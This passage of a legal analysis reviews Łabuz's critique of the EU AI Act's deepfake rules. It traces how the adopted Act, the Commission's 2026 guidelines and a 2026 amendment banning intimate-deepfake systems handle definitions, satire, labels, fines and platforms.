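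However, Łabuz treated Parliament's two rules as one group of exceptions, which makes the lighter duty for satire look more dangerous than it was. A propagandist who claimed that his video was evidently satirical would still have had to disclose that it was fake. He could have avoided a label altogether only under the older exception, by showing that using the video was necessary for free expression. Łabuz would have made a stronger case by concentrating on that exception, because it was the real loophole.

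Łabuz also gave little attention to how a single rule would affect artists. Under his design for video, a film with a digitally recreated actor might need an on-screen caption throughout. Parliament's full duty would also have required satirists to give their names "whenever possible". That could deter people who mock the powerful, and he warned that governments, especially undemocratic ones, might use the fight against deepfakes to suppress speech. In the German survey, half of the respondents saw possible uses for deepfakes in art and culture, according to Bitkom.

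Łabuz asserted that his rule would not violate freedom of speech, but he did not examine whether it was a proportionate restriction. Romero-Moreno (2024), in *Generative AI and deepfakes*, argued that even the Act's milder rules could conflict with the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The law firm Wiggin, in *EU AI Act and Deep Fakes*, made the case for the entertainment industry and asked for a legal framework that separates harmful manipulation from creative storytelling.

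Łabuz was right that satire should carry some disclosure, because viewers cannot always tell that a realistic clip is a joke. He was less convincing that the label must be identical. A notice before a feature film can inform the audience without spoiling the film, while a short social media clip needs a notice that stays with it. Parliament's lighter duty allowed for this difference, although it needed a clear rule on timing.

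### Fines and platforms

In his conclusions, Łabuz wrote that some people might "rightly accuse" the AI Act of failing to impose sanctions for breaches of the transparency obligations. He cited Holbrook (2023), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and its Human Rights Limitations*, a blog post by a law student. But the penalty clause, Article 71, does not support the accusation. Both drafts required member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act, and both set maximum fines for breaches of obligations that had no higher maximum of their own:

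| Version of Article 71(4) | Maximum fine | Maximum for companies, if higher |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft | €20 million | 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Parliament amendments | €10 million | 2% of worldwide annual turnover |

The wording slightly supports Łabuz, because paragraph 4 covered non-compliance "of the AI system", while the deepfake duty applied to the person using the system. A lawyer could have argued that the maximum fines did not apply to someone who failed to add a label. But the general duty to set penalties in paragraph 1 covered all infringements, and Parliament added the words "by any operator", a term that included professional users. Łabuz was wrong to suggest that there were no sanctions, though he could have criticised the drafting or Parliament's decision to halve the maximum fine.

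Parliament also wanted authorities setting a fine to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so deliberate deception could have led to a larger fine than carelessness.

These fines would help only if the authorities could find the person responsible. Łabuz acknowledged that identifying the makers of deepfakes is difficult, but he hoped the AI Act would put more pressure on police and politicians to deal with the problem.

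Platforms are easier to find than the people who make deepfakes. Łabuz cited Hany Farid and Hans-Jakob Schindler's view that the way people distribute and consume deepfakes can threaten democracy more than "the fake content itself". He objected that the AI Act placed no special obligations on platforms and had no explicit link to the laws that did. The Digital Services Act already allowed fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, and he wanted the AI Act to complement it by putting pressure on the makers of deepfakes and on providers. He was also open to voluntary industry measures. Meta and TikTok have since begun to require labels on AI-generated uploads, according to the legal article *Labelling deepfakes under EU law*.

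The EU sensibly kept most platform duties in the Digital Services Act, since a second set in the AI Act could have led to conflicting demands. A cross-reference would have met much of Łabuz's objection. Platforms can mark or remove a deepfake without knowing who made it, but they still have to recognise it. If the uploader does not declare it and the software that made it left no mark, platforms must rely on detection tools or user reports, and by then many people may have seen it.

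## What became law and how the paper was received, 2024 to December 2026

The European Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its deepfake rules differ from both versions Łabuz compared. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears to a person to be genuine or true.

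This definition restores the longer list of subjects, as Łabuz had asked, and omits Parliament's phrase about consent. An advertiser must therefore disclose its use of an actor's digital double even if the actor agreed to it, and a political party must disclose a faked video of its own leader rescuing flood victims.

The negotiators went against Łabuz on one point by restoring the words "to a person", whose deletion he had praised. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, point out that an image which deceives only an algorithm is therefore not a deepfake. The loss is small, because the label is meant to warn people.

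The overlap does not show that the negotiators had read his paper. The longer list came from the Commission's own draft, and earlier critics had already made several of his other demands. The rest of the adopted Act also matches his proposals only in part:

| Subject | What Łabuz wanted in 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Additional obligations, which he did not specify | Article 50(2): they must mark AI output in a machine-readable format |
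| Text | Preferably a separate provision | Article 50(4): a separate rule for text on matters of public interest |
| Satire | The same label as for other deepfakes | Article 50(4): a lighter duty for evident satire, art and fiction |
| Timing of labels | A clear rule for satire too | Article 50(5): at the latest on first exposure, for all deepfakes |
| Platforms | An explicit link to the DSA | Recital 136: a link, but no separate duty to label |
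| Fines | Sanctions for breaches of the transparency obligations | Article 99(4): up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Non-consensual sexual deepfakes | A complete ban | No specific ban until the amendment of 2026 |

### Marks, text and satire in the adopted Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. A deployer who uses such a system to make a deepfake must still add a label that people can see or hear.

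Providers do not have to mark the output if their system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input data or their meaning. Meding and Sorge showed a problem with the wording about input data. They added a pistol to one copy of a photograph and slightly changed the brightness around a hand in another. Both copies differed from the original by the same amount on a common measure of pixel differences. A provider could therefore argue that adding the pistol did not substantially alter the data, although it changed what the picture showed. Meding and Sorge recommended deleting the exception for input data and judging only the change in meaning.

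The rule on text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer need not disclose the use of AI if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. An AI-written news story with an invented quotation from a minister counts as text, not a deepfake, and needs a disclosure if nobody has checked it.

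The adopted Act is stricter on satire than either draft in one important respect, because the negotiators dropped the full exemption for deepfakes necessary for free expression and kept only the lighter duty. But they also dropped Parliament's requirement to name the maker, so a satirist can comply and remain anonymous.

The maximum fine is exactly halfway between the figures proposed by the Commission and Parliament. Article 99(4) expressly covers the transparency obligations of providers and deployers, which removes the earlier doubt about whether the maximum applied to someone who had only failed to add a label.

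Two weaknesses of the drafts remain in the Act. It does not require people to label deepfakes they make for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and deepfakes in themselves are still not classed as high-risk. The high-risk list does include systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, which is close to the extra protection for candidates that Łabuz suggested. But Parliament had already included this in its amendments of June 2023, and his paper does not discuss it. Zolynski's *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026) places the use of deepfakes in elections in the high-risk category. That is too broad for ordinary video software, because the category depends on the purpose the provider intends.

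The final list also leaves out police tools for detecting deepfakes, as Łabuz wanted. It keeps the entry on evaluating evidence, which he had asked the negotiators to clarify.

### Łabuz's verdict in 2024

Łabuz returned to the subject in *Deep fakes and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (*Policy & Internet*, 2024), once the Act's text was final. He credited the EU with progress during the negotiations but argued that the Act should be only the start of stricter protection for individuals, because it left some deepfakes "unregulated or poorly regulated".

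Łabuz summarised the article in a University of Sydney blog post, *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*, and called the failure to address sexual deepfakes "the biggest shortcoming" of the Act's deepfake rules. He thought lawmakers had concentrated on disinformation and political processes, although non-consensual pornography was a key use of deepfake video and disproportionately targeted women. In 2023 he had asked for a recital describing the harm that deepfakes cause. The adopted recitals mention deception, fraud and manipulation, but he complained that the EU had missed the chance to refer to the women targeted by deepfake pornography "even symbolically".

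Łabuz welcomed the definition for the range of subjects it covers and for leaving out text. But he objected that three EU laws described deepfakes in slightly different ways, and that the AI Act alone contained two descriptions. One of the Act's recitals requires content to resemble its subject "appreciably", a word missing from the definition in Article 3(60). He warned in the post that such differences might cause problems of interpretation. However, Meding and Sorge cite his article for the view that the absence of "appreciably" has no practical influence.

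Łabuz was also less critical of how the Act relates to platform law than he had been in 2023. He now called the link to the DSA crucial and expected platforms to make private users label their deepfakes, which the Act itself does not do. He regarded the rules as "a transitional phase" and said he was optimistic that national laws and later revisions would improve them.

### How other scholars used the 2023 paper

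The paper had a modest reception. Scholars cited it mainly for background, and some who discussed the adopted Act cited the 2024 article instead.

Felipe Romero-Moreno, of the University of Hertfordshire, cited Łabuz's paper twice in his 2024 article on deepfakes and human rights. He first cited it for the structure of the Act, which he divided into the definition in Article 3(60), the obligations in Article 50, and Recitals 132 to 137. Those numbers come from the final Act. Łabuz's paper was published in October 2023, before that numbering existed, and discusses draft Articles 3(1) and 52(3) instead.

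Romero-Moreno also cited Łabuz's warning that people could disguise harmful narratives as satire. He added that the "just a joke" excuse might enable hate speech and make extremism seem normal.

Romero-Moreno's main proposal was to classify AI intended for electoral disinformation, extortion or sexual abuse material as high-risk. This resembles Łabuz's idea of moving narrow groups of deepfakes into that category, but it did not come from Łabuz. Romero-Moreno had already proposed it in a preprint he uploaded on 2 October 2023, more than three weeks before Łabuz's paper appeared.

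A serious weakness of the proposal is that it would let providers legally sell software designed for extortion once they met the requirements for high-risk systems. Such software should not be on sale at all, however accurate and well documented it is. A ban is better for tools with no legitimate purpose.

Meding and Sorge cited the 2023 paper once, for the point that other EU laws also regulate deepfakes. Łabuz had worried that Parliament's definition covered too little. Meding and Sorge instead thought the final definition left too much unclear, because all digital photographs undergo some processing and AI now does part of it.

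They gave two examples from smartphones:

- **Samsung's moon photographs:** some phones recognise the moon and add detail that the camera did not capture. Meding and Sorge thought the result was usually authentic, since the picture still shows the real moon. It could become a deepfake if the software mistook another object for the moon.
- **Google's "Best Take":** this feature replaces a face in a group photograph with a better one from the same series. The picture then shows a moment that never happened. Someone who had stopped smiling because the others were laughing at them might appear to be enjoying the joke.

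They concluded that a "Best Take" picture could well be a deepfake. But they did not think the definition was unworkable, because authorities and courts had enough room to decide individual cases sensibly. Their examples are a useful correction to Łabuz's approach, which concentrates on wholly fabricated scenes and barely covers ordinary editing.

### The dispute over the word "existing"

The adopted definition covers content that resembles "existing" subjects. In a 2025 article, Łabuz warned that a literal reading of this word could exclude deepfakes that show no identifiable, pre-existing person, object, place or event. The restored list of subjects would then protect viewers less than it seemed to. For instance, an invented explosion is not an existing event, even if the building in the picture is real.

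In *Labelling deepfakes under EU law*, Dominik Gabor read the word this narrowly and called it an error by the legislator. He gave the example of a fraudster who uses an AI-generated police officer to deceive an elderly person. Because the officer does not exist, Gabor thought the fake would fall outside the definition, however convincing it was.

Łabuz proposed a teleological interpretation, which reads the provision in light of its purpose. Its purpose is to prevent deception, and an invented officer can deceive as well as a copy of a real one. Zolynski reached a similar conclusion in 2026. She argued that the word "events" suggests lawmakers meant to include complete fabrications, and that excluding them would conflict with the Act's aim of limiting public manipulation.

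The European Commission took the broad view in July 2026. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), content can count as a deep fake if it resembles something that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". A realistic imaginary police officer meets this test, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

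This reading serves the Act's purpose but stretches the text, because it treats things that could exist as "existing". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. A company facing a fine could argue that "existing" must exclude more than things that could not exist, such as dragons and flying people. Deleting the word would be safer than relying on the guidelines.

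### The guidelines on intent, satire and labels

The European Commission published the guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the labelling duty began to apply on 2 August. They also settle the question of intent, as far as guidelines can. The test is objective, so content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not mean to mislead anyone. This contradicts Łabuz's 2023 claim that a deepfake by its nature implies an intent to deceive. Zolynski also found no requirement of intent in the wording.

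The guidelines do take account of context, which Łabuz had found lacking in Parliament's definition. Deployers must consider where the content will appear and what the audience will expect. An AI-generated prairie behind real actors in a film is not a deepfake, but an actor digitally made to look younger can be one. Content that the average viewer would recognize as fake may still be a deepfake if children or elderly people are likely to watch it and would be deceived. The restored words "to a person" thus give vulnerable viewers some protection.

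The Commission interprets the lighter regime for satire strictly, applying it only if the work's satirical, artistic or fictional nature is evident to its audience. Deployers should consider the work's style, where it is published and what the audience expects. Ambiguous content must carry a standard label. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the informative side prevails, so a video in the style of a news report would still need the standard label even if it contained a few jokes.

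This addresses much of Łabuz's fear of the "just joking" defence without requiring the same label for everything, but it does not solve the problem of clips that lose their context. Deployers need not allow for third parties who spread a deepfake beyond its reasonably foreseeable audience. A comedy programme could therefore use a discreet notice suited to its own viewers, and a stranger could repost a 20-second clip without the notice. Łabuz's permanent on-screen text would help more in that situation.

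The rules on the form of labels are looser than Łabuz wanted. He proposed text throughout a video and spoken notices at the beginning and end of a recording, but Article 50 requires neither. It does require a disclosure that people can see or hear without special tools or extra steps, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark. Deployers may demonstrate compliance by following an officially approved code of practice on labelling, as the Act provides. Following a code is voluntary, so designs can vary more than they could under a single rule.

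The guidelines also confirm that the DSA's provision on marking, unlike the AI Act, covers fakes made without AI. Łabuz had wanted the two laws to use identical descriptions, but the European Commission treats them as complementary. A platform that only distributes other people's deepfakes is not a deployer, but it can offer a labelling tool that deployers may use to meet their labelling duty. This is a practical form of the cooperation between the two laws that Łabuz had called for.

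### The ban on systems that make intimate deepfakes

Zolynski noted that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines mentioned non-consensual intimate images as a possible case of the practices Article 5 already prohibited. She doubted that such images would meet the strict conditions of those prohibitions and called the lack of an explicit ban very controversial.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a provision through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They justified it by the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. A recital describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, "in particular" against women. Two years earlier, Łabuz had complained that the AI Act's recitals ignored victims of such material. The new recitals acknowledge them but do not attribute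 the change to him or to any other scholar.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. For intimate deepfakes of adults, it works as follows:

- **Providers** may not market a system intended to make such material without the consent of the person shown. They also may not market a general system if it can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.
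- **Deployers** may not use any AI system for the purpose of making such material, even if the system is otherwise legal. Accidental output does not count.
- **The material** must realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

Safeguards can include removing material from the training data, training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. A provider's measures must match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of misuse, but they do not have to make it impossible. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

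The Act's reliance on the provider's stated purpose had weakened its treatment of deepfakes from the beginning. The rule for general systems solves this problem, because foreseeable misuse now counts as well under the new ban. The rule also gives concrete form to Łabuz's vague demand for more obligations on providers, who are easier to find than individual abusers and can stop many fakes before anyone makes them.

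Łabuz proposed prohibiting the creation and dissemination of sexual deepfakes. The amendment instead prohibits supplying certain AI systems and using them to make such deepfakes, but not sharing a finished image. Since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may also fall outside the prohibition.

Criminal law covers part of this gap. Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women, adopted on 14 May 2024, requires member states to punish people who make or alter sexually explicit material of someone without consent, with or without AI, and then make it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law. France has punished the publication of synthetic intimate images since 2024, according to Zolynski.

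In the blog post for the University of Sydney, Łabuz said the directive only partially made up for the omission in the AI Act. The 2026 amendment narrows the gap further by covering the tools. But the directive does not require countries to punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it, or shows it only to a few friends. The complete ban on creation he proposed would have covered both cases. For now, that protection depends on national law.
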